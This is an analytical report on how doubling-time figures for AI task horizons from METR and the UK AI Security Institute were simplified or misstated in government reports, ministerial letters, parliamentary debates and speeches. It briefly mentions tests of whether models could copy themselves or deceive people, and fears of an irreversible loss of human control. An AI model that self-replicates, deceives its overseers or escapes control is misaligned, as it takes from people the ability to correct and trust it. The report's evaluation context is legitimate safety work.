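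Most people who come across a government report see only a web page or a news story about it. The White House's web page for *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* contains only the introduction, which mentions neither METR nor task length. The introduction describes many measures of AI as "doubling every few months" without naming them. The phrase groups METR's figure with computing power, revenue and prices.

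ComplexDiscovery's *White House AI Report* (2026), an article for readers in legal technology, went further. It compared the coming split in the world economy with the Industrial Revolution and said that, according to the Council, "what once took decades now unfolds in months". The Council had written that a few indicators double in months, but it had not written that economies diverge that quickly. Its discussion of productivity points the other way, since gains from earlier technologies took a decade or more to appear.

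Other coverage focused on competition between countries. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) described the report's main purpose as documenting a growing divide between wealthy countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind. It also quoted the Council's conclusion that AI could greatly increase the GDP of countries that embrace it. That argument requires only that AI is advancing quickly, so the exact doubling time hardly matters.

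### How the International AI Safety Report described the trend

A month after the Council's report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described the same trend in much more detail. An international group of scientists wrote this review of the evidence on advanced AI for policymakers, under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The writing team had full control of the text, however, so the report's statements are not the positions of those governments.

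The team worded the trend differently in different parts of the report. In the list of key developments near the front, they wrote that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. These figures fit a seven-month doubling time, which multiplies task length by 3.3 in a year. The list gives no success rate, and readers can work out only from section 1.3 that "reliably" means about 80% of the time.

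"Reliably" has no fixed meaning in this field. In March 2025, METR wrote that the best models could "only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long", meaning tasks at which they succeeded almost every time. A minister who compared the two documents might think that the length of tasks models could reliably complete had risen from a few minutes to half an hour within a year, but part of that apparent gain comes from a lower standard of reliability.

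In section 1.1, on how AI systems work, the team says that the "complexity" of software benchmark tasks doubles about every seven months. METR measures how long tasks take humans, which differs from complexity because a long task can be simple. The section also omits the success rate, though it specifies software benchmarks and refers readers to the next section.

Section 1.2, on current capabilities, includes details that the Council's text omits. The best systems succeed only half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes, roughly a fifth as long. The team concludes that dependable automation of long or complex work "remains infeasible" for now, and it lists multi-day projects among the things that most experts agree AI cannot carry out independently.

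The 50% time horizon is about five times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of about 2.3 doublings. If both horizons double every seven months, the best agents reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 16 months after they reach 50%.

The team's trend chart in section 1.3 uses the 80% horizon, with a doubling time of about seven months. From this they calculate that, if the trend continues, AI systems could complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Those dates fit the doubling time. From half an hour in December 2025, the 80% horizon would reach four hours after three doublings, in September 2027, and a 40-hour working week in about August 2029.

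METR had drawn a more dramatic conclusion from the same data, predicting that AI could complete month-long projects by the end of the decade. Most of the difference probably comes from the success rate. A month has about 21 working days, and one fifth of that is roughly four days. An official could therefore quote "a month" or "several days" for the same year and trend, and a listener who did not know the success rates would think the forecasts disagreed.

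The report also gives reasons to doubt its own projection. An 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional settings where nobody checks the work. Performance falls as tasks get longer, so new inventions may be needed to reach a standard fit for commercial use. The test tasks also lack "messy" features of real software work, such as incomplete information, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others. Few projections exist for fields outside software, and it is unclear whether the gains will carry over to fields that have less training data or where success is harder to judge.

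Including these caveats is far better than citing the doubling time alone, but the two passages that set out the projection omit METR's published confidence interval and the steeper growth since 2024. The team could not have used METR's January 2026 estimates, because it considered only evidence published before December 2025.

### Task length in the OECD scenarios

The same section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios also describe AI partly by the length of tasks it can do. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that would take people hours, but still have reliability problems. The writing team cites Kwa and colleagues' paper for this. If rapid progress continues, AI can complete many professional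 tasks in digital environments that might take a person a month.

METR's team projected several days, for well-specified software tasks at 80% success. The month in the OECD's scenario applies to professional work in general, with no success rate given. The scenario describes one plausible future, which the OECD based on several kinds of evidence, and the month cannot be calculated from METR's projection alone. A reader could easily mistake the month for the result of METR's trend, since the team's own projection appears a few pages earlier.

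The scenarios also carry less official weight than the OECD's name suggests. They come from a working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which opens with a notice against reporting it as the official views of the OECD or its member countries. The writing team describes the scenarios as the OECD's without qualification. A politician who said "the OECD expects AI to do a month's work by 2030" would misstate both the source and the claim, since the paper treats all four scenarios as plausible.

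### The wordings compared

The table gives each document's statement about the trend. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it separates the list of key developments from the later sections where the statements differ.

| Document | Wording | Success rate stated? | Task type stated? | Uncertainty stated? | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, January 2026 | "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years" | 50%, only in the chart's title | Software engineering, only in the chart's title | None for the doubling time, but a warning about what agents cannot do | AI can manage larger projects on its own |
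| White House, web introduction to that report | "many of these metrics are doubling every few months" | No | No | Only that AI's future impact is uncertain | Future AI will probably be very different |
| White House, Economic Report of the President, April 2026 | As in January, with a reference to the chart | 50%, only in the chart's title | Software engineering, only in the chart's title | As in January | As in January |
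| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | Key developments: half-hour tasks "reliably"; section 1.3: doubling "roughly every seven months" | Key developments: no; section 1.2: 50% and 80%; section 1.3: 80% | Yes, programming or software | Section 1.3: limits of an 80% success rate, unrealistic tests and possible changes in the trend, but no interval | Software tasks of several days by 2030, if the trend continues |

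In each of these documents, the part that most people read omits the conditions attached to the figure. The Council gives the success rate only in a chart title, and Bengio's team gives it only in the later sections. Anyone preparing a speech or a briefing is likely to start from an introduction or a list of key points, and so may miss it.

The executive summary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that performance in some areas "is doubling every eight months" on the institute's own measurements, but does not specify the unit being measured. When the institute compared its more recent estimates with METR's, it found them close, but noted that it had timed only a few people on its six longest tasks and that only a small number of models determined its trend line.

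## How a British cyber measurement became a warning to business

In April 2026, two British ministers wrote to business leaders that the capabilities of leading AI models were doubling every four months. They attributed the figure to AISI, but AISI's measurement covered only the length of the cyber tasks that AI agents could complete in its tests. Its latest known estimate of the doubling time for that length was 4.7 months, published four weeks after the ministers wrote.

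### How AISI measures cyber tasks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates its doubling time from a set of tasks it calls its narrow cyber suite. In each task, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks are self-contained and test skills such as attacking a web application or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI's May 2026 blog post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, explains the method and warns that the suite covers only some of the skills a real attack needs.

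AISI applied METR's method to a different kind of work. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

METR's best-known figures are 50% horizons, but AISI's post concentrates on the 80% horizon without giving a reason. The limited range of AISI's task suite was probably part of the reason, since the longest task takes a human expert 12 hours and the newest models pass nearly all the long ones. These models' 50% horizons would lie even further beyond the suite's range.

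AISI also limits each agent to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, so the cap restricts how much an agent can read, reason and try. AISI accepts that the cap and its simple scaffold lead it to understate what models can do. In its larger simulated attacks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that scores would still rise with more. It keeps the lower cap so that it can compare models over time. Without that cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

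The cap may also make progress look slower. AISI found that raising the cap helps recent models more than older ones, so a low cap holds back the newest models most.

In an example of how to read a result in full, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if it has 2.5 million tokens for each task and the tasks resemble those in the suite.

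### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the task horizon was doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. AISI gave the same figure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which charts the 50% horizon rising from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. It described eight months as "an estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time could have been shorter. Experts estimated all the human completion times used in the chart.

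In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. That was when the first reasoning models appeared, models that work through a problem step by step before they answer. When AISI left out any single model, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI described the change in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months as an acceleration. Some of the change may come from the second estimate's later starting point, since starting later also shortens METR's doubling times. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, so the two estimates share about a year of models and do not describe separate, successive periods.

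Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because they failed almost none of its tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. AISI wrote in May that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

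### What the ministers wrote

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published their open letter on 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they cited AISI's assessment that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously". Frontier models are the most advanced available.

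The biggest change from AISI's measurement is that the warning refers to "capabilities" instead of task length. A task length can double, for example from 16 minutes to 32. Because "capabilities" have no unit, a company director could take the warning to mean that AI finds twice as many weaknesses every four months, or that twice as many attacks succeed, neither of which AISI had measured.

The sentence also omits the word "cyber", though a reader of the whole letter could infer it, because the letter is about cyber threats and the previous sentence refers to "AI cyber capabilities". But in the next sentence Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the finding mattered partly because it showed how fast "AI capabilities are increasing", so they were already treating a result about cyber tasks as evidence about AI in general.

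The ministers left out the 80% success rate, the test suite and the token cap. They also did not say that eight months was an upper bound, which made the fall from eight to four months look more certain than it was. A director could not tell from the letter that the figure came from self-contained exercises.

Shortening the doubling time from 4.7 months to four raises the implied growth from 5.9-fold to eightfold a year. After a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 94 minutes at AISI's rate, 128 at the ministers' rate, and 45 at the old eight-month rate. Both faster rates are a large change from the old one, and the choice between them matters less than the loss of the unit.

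### Where "four" came from

The public record does not show where the ministers got the figure. Their letter mentions the AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, but that report gives test scores and no doubling time. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

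These scores support the ministers' statement that Mythos Preview was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had assessed before, but they do not show a rate of growth. AISI does not calculate horizons from its simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, because it had only two of them in the spring.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
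|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | From early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Ministers' letter, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 4 months | 8× |
| AISI's fit to METR's results, May 2026 | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview | 7.2×, or 8× |

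Someone may have dropped the decimal from 4.7, though ordinary rounding would give five. Or the ministers' officials may have been thinking of METR's results. METR's January estimate of 131 days for models since 2023 is about 4.3 months, and AISI's own fit to METR's results gives almost the same figure. But the ministers named AISI and compared the figure with AISI's earlier eight months. METR tests software tasks, so if the four months came from METR, the ministers compared doubling times for two different kinds of work.

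Perhaps more likely, AISI updated its own estimate after testing Mythos Preview, got a shorter doubling time and passed it to ministers privately. This would also fit the ministers' remark that recent tests, including those of Mythos Preview, showed cyber capabilities accelerating faster than expected, but there is no published evidence that it happened. If it did, the ministers' figure depended heavily on one new model, and a month later AISI still could not say whether that model belonged to a new trend.

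AISI published its fuller explanation on Wednesday 13 May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Until then, a careful reader could find the eight-month figure in AISI's published work but could not check the four-month one. The May post gave the caveats, the February estimate of 4.7 months and the comparison with METR. It did not mention the letter or explain the figure in it.

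### What the letter asked firms to do

Kendall and Jarvis asked company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting if they had not done so recently, and to rehearse how they would respond to a serious incident. They asked firms to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections against common attacks, and to require it of their suppliers. They also asked firms to follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, and to sign up for its free service that warns of possible attacks.

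The ministers' advice does not depend on the doubling time. They wrote that the defences against AI-driven attacks were "the same cyber hygiene measures" they recommended against ordinary ones. They added that most successful attacks exploited simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups.

A week later, Jarvis spoke at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, in Glasgow. In the published text, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026), he referred to the letter and to AISI's testing but gave no doubling figure. He instead conveyed speed by saying that the threat was changing faster than any previous government had had to confront, and that "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy."

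Jarvis used this to argue for a larger programme. He announced £90 million for cyber resilience, which the UK Government press release for the speech says covers three years, and called on AI companies to help the government build automated defences for critical national networks. He also announced a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, which would commit companies to much the same steps as the letter. As evidence of present danger, he cited more than 200 "nationally significant" incidents in a year and a report that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. This evidence suited his argument better than a doubling time because it concerns actual attacks and weaknesses.

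### How the claim spread

techUK, the technology industry's trade body, repeated the figure the day after the letter. Its *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) attributed the figure to "AISI's latest report" and, like the ministers, omitted the word "cyber", saying that frontier model capabilities were doubling. The attribution suggested that AISI had published the figure, but AISI's report on Mythos Preview did not contain it, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave eight months.

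Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* also reported that frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, "according to the AISI". The article was about cyber security, so its readers would probably have understood the context, but the sentence would lose that context if quoted elsewhere.

In *UK faces "perfect storm" for cyber security*, which advises company boards, the law firm Slaughter and May repeated the four-month doubling time and linked it to a fall in the time between a break-in and the attack that follows. The firm wrote that this interval used to be weeks or months and can now be less than an hour. AISI's tests do not measure how quickly criminals act after they enter a network, and an agent's horizon can double without the agent working any faster.

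Some coverage still limited the claim to cyber capabilities. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reported that "AI cyber capabilities" were doubling every four months. It said government-backed tests showed this, a firmer claim than the ministers' "assess".

Reports became more accurate after AISI's May post, though some still described task length as capability. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* correctly said that the length of cyber tasks was doubling and quoted AISI's doubt about a new trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* included the doubt but wrote that "cyber capabilities" were doubling. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* included AISI's warning against treating one benchmark as a precise measure, but described METR's software task length as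 "software-engineering capability".

AISI had encouraged this looser wording. In the title of its post on how fast cyber capability is advancing, it used the word "capability", which is as vague as "performance" in the summary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The ministers and journalists repeated the shorthand without the explanation that accompanied it.

In June, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, gave a more accurate figure. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Knighton (2026) said that the cyber time horizon was doubling "every four or five months", which almost exactly matches AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months. But he introduced the chart as showing that the time AI takes to complete tasks was falling sharply. The hours on the chart actually measure human working time, and they are rising.

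### Whether the short version was good enough

The best argument for the ministers' wording is that their readers needed to act and mostly had not. City AM's *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow* reported that month that only 1% of UK businesses held Cyber Essentials certification. Many of the directors the letter was meant for would have stopped reading if it had opened with success rates and token limits. A firm without backups also needs them whether task length doubles every four months or every eight.

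The tests understated what the models could do. The AI Security Institute later found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So firms could not count on restricted access to Mythos Preview to protect them for long.

Later tests also supported the warning that capabilities would rise quickly. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had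 completed in April, and AISI had not planted a route through it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down.

GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve Zero Energy. That running time is not a task horizon, and success on one range cannot confirm a four-month doubling time.

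The short wording can mislead because a doubled horizon does not mean doubled harm, or even a doubled success rate. For the invented model in the first section, whose success curve has a slope of 0.6, doubling the horizon from one hour to two raises the success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to 65%. Harm also depends on how many people attempt attacks, what they attack, and whether anyone notices in time.

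AISI's ranges in April had no human defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had no defence team either, and AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally block harmful requests. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's report that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The results also gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

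The NCSC's incident counts have not grown at the rate AISI measured for task length. The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, compared with the more than 200 that Jarvis had cited for the year before. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would have grown nearly sixfold in those 12 months. The counts are comparable only if the NCSC defined such incidents the same way in both years, and Mythos Preview could have affected only the later part of the count because it appeared less than five months before the period ended. Still, a reader who took the letter to mean that attacks would double every four months would have been badly wrong about that year.

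Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines this objection. The objection is a good reply to predictions of immediate disaster but a weak one to the ministers, who were asking firms to prepare for the coming year. Criminals may need time to adopt new tools, and many successful attacks never become public.

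More recent evidence suggests that harm can arrive suddenly after such a delay. In November 2026 alone, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase could reflect greater awareness, since victims who have heard warnings about AI are more likely to look for it and report it. But even if the whole increase was real, a sharp jump after six quiet months does not fit a steady doubling every four months.

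The known ways into companies also show that AISI's measure is only loosely related to their risk. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote-access services. AISI's suite tests skills relevant to attacking applications. Phishing and account theft depend more on deceiving people, and an AI system can make them easier to carry out even if it cannot complete longer technical tasks.

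The ministers were right to send a short warning, and their advice was sound. The doubling time added little to that advice except urgency, and a board that used it to predict losses or set a security budget would have been relying on something AISI never measured. It was reasonable to omit the token cap for brevity, but the ministers should have kept the word "cyber". Omitting it allowed a result from self-contained security exercises to circulate as a government finding about AI as a whole.

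## How the figure was used in speeches, hearings and parliamentary debates

British legislators rarely cited a doubling time when they debated AI. More than 40 people spoke in four parliamentary sessions on AI safety and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) between 10 December 2025 and 3 February 2026. Many said that AI was advancing fast, but none gave a doubling time.

Listeners can check a doubling time against a published measurement. They can also check a paraphrase such as "more quickly than anticipated" against the report it summarises, if the speaker names the report. When a speaker says only that AI is moving at an unprecedented pace and gives no source, listeners have nothing to check the claim against.

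| Date | Speaker | Claim about speed | Source named | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Iqbal Mohamed, independent MP | "at a pace we have never seen before" | None | An AI bill |
| 8 January 2026 | Viscount Camrose, Conservative | "far faster than anyone has expected" | None | An agreed definition of human-level AI and more British leadership on standards |
| 26 January 2026 | Baroness Lloyd, minister | "a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the past 18 months" | AISI | To show that the government was following the risks |
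| 3 February 2026 | Lord Tarassenko, independent | "improving more quickly than anticipated" | International AI Safety Report | An expert commission |
| 25 February 2026 | Lord Pitkeathley, Labour | "doubling roughly every eight months" | None | A test of the government's assumptions about jobs |

### An eight-month doubling time in a question about jobs

Lord Pitkeathley asked ministers in the House of Lords to speed up AISI's research into how changes in the labour market could threaten economic stability. He then said that AI capability "in some domains" was doubling roughly every eight months, and mentioned estimates of net job losses of around 8%. He asked whether the government should test what would happen if AI displaced workers much faster than new jobs appeared. The website Parallel Parliament, which republishes the official record, includes the exchange in *AI* (2026).

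Pitkeathley named no source for either number. The doubling time almost certainly came from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. He said "in some domains", keeping a qualification from the report's summary that two ministers left out when they wrote to business leaders in April.

But AISI had measured the length of cyber tasks, and he was asking about employment. Agents' progress at breaking into computer systems is little evidence of how many administrators or accountants a company will need. METR's seven-month figure would have suited his question slightly better, because it covers software work, which employs many people.

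The figure was also becoming outdated. AISI's internal estimate fell to 4.7 months that February, so if anything he understated the recent trend.

His request would have been reasonable even without a doubling time. A government runs a stress test to find out what it would do if something bad happened, so the scenario has to be plausible and damaging, but nobody has to prove that it will happen. A doubling time would have been more useful for setting the timing, such as whether the test should assume heavy job losses in two years or in ten.

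Lord Leong, a government whip, answered for ministers and said they were planning for all possible outcomes. He mentioned a new government unit on the future of work and a target of equipping 10 million workers with AI skills. He spoke of "these rapidly advancing capabilities" but neither repeated nor questioned the figure. He did not say whether the government would run the test.

A month earlier, on 22 January, Pitkeathley had asked a vaguer question about how well Britain had prepared for "rapidly advancing artificial intelligence" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same exchange, which also appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, another peer asked how ministers would keep control of autonomous systems before it was too late. The government said in its reply that "Progress has never been risk-free."

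### What "more quickly than anticipated" leaves out

Lord Tarassenko spoke on 3 February, the day the International AI Safety Report came out. He described faster-than-anticipated improvement as one of the report's key findings (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked the government to set up a commission or working group, convened by AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI.

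The claim that progress is faster than anticipated implies a forecast, but Tarassenko did not say whose. The seven-month doubling time in the report would not support the claim by itself, because METR had published the same rate almost a year earlier, and anyone who extended that trend would have anticipated as much progress. The shorter doubling times that METR published in January 2026 would be better evidence, but they came too late for the report. The report covered much more than task length, so the claim may have been based on other evidence.

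Tarassenko also referred to "this increasing rate of progress", which could mean that the task horizon gains more hours in each period or, more strongly, that the doubling time itself is getting shorter. A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months gains one hour in the first seven months, two in the next seven and four in the seven after that, even though its doubling time is constant. An expert group might be worthwhile in either case, but the two interpretations would lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

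Leong replied that AISI was testing leading models against "clear red lines", including whether they could copy themselves or deceive people. He neither accepted nor rejected the commission. He also said that AISI had carried out more than 30 such tests in the last couple of months. On 8 January he had said that it had tested more than 30 models, without limiting this to a recent period, so the later figure probably covered the institute's whole record.

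Another claim became stronger during the same session. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government expected superintelligence. Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that it was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", which turned the opinion of some experts into a general expectation and shortened the timeline from about four years to two. She also asked when ministers would regulate.

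Leong did not correct her. A few minutes later Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that most experts predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental work) between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Leong told him he was "absolutely right", though he seems to have meant Ranger's point about small firms struggling to win government contracts. Peers had heard three different timescales, and nobody had explained the evidence for any of them.

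Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, gave a safer paraphrase on 26 January, when a peer asked about the economic risks of superintelligence. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records her saying that AISI had reported a sharp rise in capabilities, with continued growth "almost certain". She gave no growth rate, so her statement would be true whether capabilities doubled every eight months or every five years.

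Three days later, Lloyd told the Lords that "we cannot be sure how AI will develop" over the next five, 10 or 20 years. The two statements are compatible, because it is easier to predict that AI will improve next year than to predict what it will do in 2036. But each statement on its own gives a very different impression of the government's view.

### Speed without a measurement

Iqbal Mohamed opened the debate of 10 December in Westminster Hall, where MPs can discuss a subject but cannot vote on it. To support his case for an AI bill, he cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a spying campaign in which AI had reportedly done 80% to 90% of the work of breaking into its targets (Parallel Parliament, 2025). These examples are evidence of what AI can do, but not of how fast it is improving. METR's doubling time had been public for nine months by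 then.

A likely reason nobody used the doubling time is that the speakers wanted to show that AI was dangerous, and warnings from well-known scientists did this more directly. Mohamed quoted three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, on the risk of losing control. Arguing from a growth rate for software tasks to the same conclusion would have taken several more steps. Lack of time does not explain the omission, because although most backbench MPs had only three minutes each, a doubling time can be stated in one sentence.

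Campaigners may also have influenced which evidence speakers cited. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare, and several peers in the January debates thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. Some material came up repeatedly. On 8 January Lord Goldsmith quoted the head of Anthropic as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, and Lord Clement-Jones used the same remark three weeks later.

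On 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and quoted an AISI report from the previous month. It was almost certainly the report that gives an eight-month doubling time in its summary, but he quoted a passage about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That passage suited his argument better than the doubling time, because agents' ability to complete longer cyber tasks does not show that they would escape human control.

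How urgently the world needs a moratorium does depend on the speed of AI progress, however, and the peers mostly described that speed by giving dates. Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate of 8 January recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), said that superintelligence could come as early as 2030 and that there might be only about five years in which to act. Baroness Cass feared there could be less time. On 29 January Clement-Jones said that many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years. None of them explained where these dates came from, so listeners could not tell whether they were based on a measured trend, a survey or an executive's guess.

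Viscount Camrose's claim that AI was moving "far faster than anyone has expected" is wrong if taken literally. Some people had seen a reasonable case that the best model would have a much longer task horizon by August 2025 than it did. Camrose was comparing the present with 1999, when he took his first university course on AI and AGI was mostly a thought experiment. Progress since then has been astonishing, but the total change over 27 years is weak evidence of the rate in any one year.

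### Speakers who doubted rapid progress or resisted new rules

The peers' views on how fast AI would advance did not determine their views on regulation. Baroness Bennett, of the Green Party, said on 8 January that there was a great deal of hype about AGI and that a growing number of experts doubted today's language models could lead to it. But she did not use this to argue against oversight. She described a power cut that had just hit 45,000 households in Berlin, and asked what would happen to public services that relied on AI if they lost electricity or data.

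Lord Patel said in the moratorium debate that "the timelines are long" and that moratoriums would not work, but he supported measured regulation and cooperation with other countries. Tarassenko also thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He nevertheless expected the next generation of models to reach an early level of general AI, and he wanted the government to consult on regulating it.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, opposed a one-sided moratorium. He argued that superintelligence might be so powerful that whoever built it first would probably win everything, and he would rather that was a Western country than North Korea or al-Qaeda. A shorter doubling time would equally strengthen his case against pausing alone and Hunt's case for a treaty. They disagreed about whether hostile states and groups could evade an agreement, which no measurement of AI agents can settle.

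MPs who were wary of broad legislation could also cite speed as a reason. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives on 10 December, said that "rapidly evolving innovations" made AI hard to regulate and advised against following the European Union. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, said that most of the harms under discussion already existed and that AI made them quicker and easier to cause. He wanted Parliament to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself.

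Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, had the most practical evidence of AI's limits. A start-up in his constituency had built an AI version of him to answer questions from the public. It was interesting under loose restrictions, but people could lead it into saying false things, and tightening the restrictions made it hard to tell from an ordinary chatbot. He read thousands of transcripts himself, found that the system "created far more work for me", and decided that month to shut it down.

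Sewards still called the technology incredible and asked ministers to give businesses room to experiment. One prototype is weak evidence about the best models, which may have been far more capable. But a task horizon does not include the work of checking an agent's output, which Sewards had to do by reading what his AI double had told his constituents. In a test, a program can check the agent's answer automatically.

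### How ministers answered

The technology minister Kanishka Narayan closed the December debate by saying that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that companies used the findings to improve their safeguards. He said that regulators should deal with most AI where people use it. He gave no date for a bill, saying the government did "not speculate on legislation". MPs then resolved only that they had "considered AI safety".

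Ministers in the Lords gave much the same reply in January. Leong and Lloyd, speaking three weeks apart, said in nearly identical words that they did not know how AI would develop over five, 10 or 20 years. Leong added that it might be less than five.

The number of models AISI has tested does not show what it found. Its doubling time for cyber tasks was public by the time of the January debates, but ministers did not mention it there, where peers were asking for legislation. In April, two of their colleagues gave businesses a shorter doubling time to persuade them to improve their defences. Telling Parliament that capabilities were doubling every few months would have made it harder for ministers to justify delaying a promised bill, though the difference between January and April may only reflect who was speaking and on what subject.

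Ministers cited a much smaller figure when discussing the economy. On 13 April, two days before the letter to businesses, Lloyd answered a question about AI and employment by citing an OECD estimate that widespread adoption could raise UK productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The doubling time in the letter implies eightfold growth a year in AISI's measure of what AI agents can do in tests. Both figures could be right, because the OECD was estimating economic output rather than AI capability. But someone who heard only the OECD estimate would expect much less change over the decade than someone who heard only the doubling time.

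Ministers were still citing AISI's work in the summer. In a Lords answer on AI legislation on 16 July, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government mentioned a planned "regulation for growth Bill" and AISI's understanding of model capabilities "as they advance", but did not connect the bill to a doubling time.

### Exponential growth in a Federal Reserve speech

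Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described three possible futures in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech to business economists in New York on 17 February 2026. They were gradual adoption, very rapid growth and a stall. In the rapid scenario, which Barr called a "jobless boom", AI capabilities "grow exponentially" and firms adopt them extremely quickly. The economy becomes vastly more productive, but layoffs soar and many people become "essentially unemployable".

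"Exponentially" does not specify how fast something grows. Savings that earn 3% interest a year grow exponentially but take about 23 years to double. Barr gave neither a doubling time nor a source for his scenario, although the published speech has 33 notes.

One of those notes cites METR's 2025 paper on task horizons. Barr used it, together with a magazine article on drug development, to support his claim that AI was already changing drug discovery, customer service and computer coding. The paper is poor evidence for that, because METR tested agents on set tasks and did not study whether companies were writing software any faster. It would have better supported his statement three sentences earlier that AI capabilities had "improved rapidly", for which he relied on a Stanford report about benchmark scores. A citation count would include the speech as a use of METR's work, although Barr never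 mentioned the trend in task horizons.

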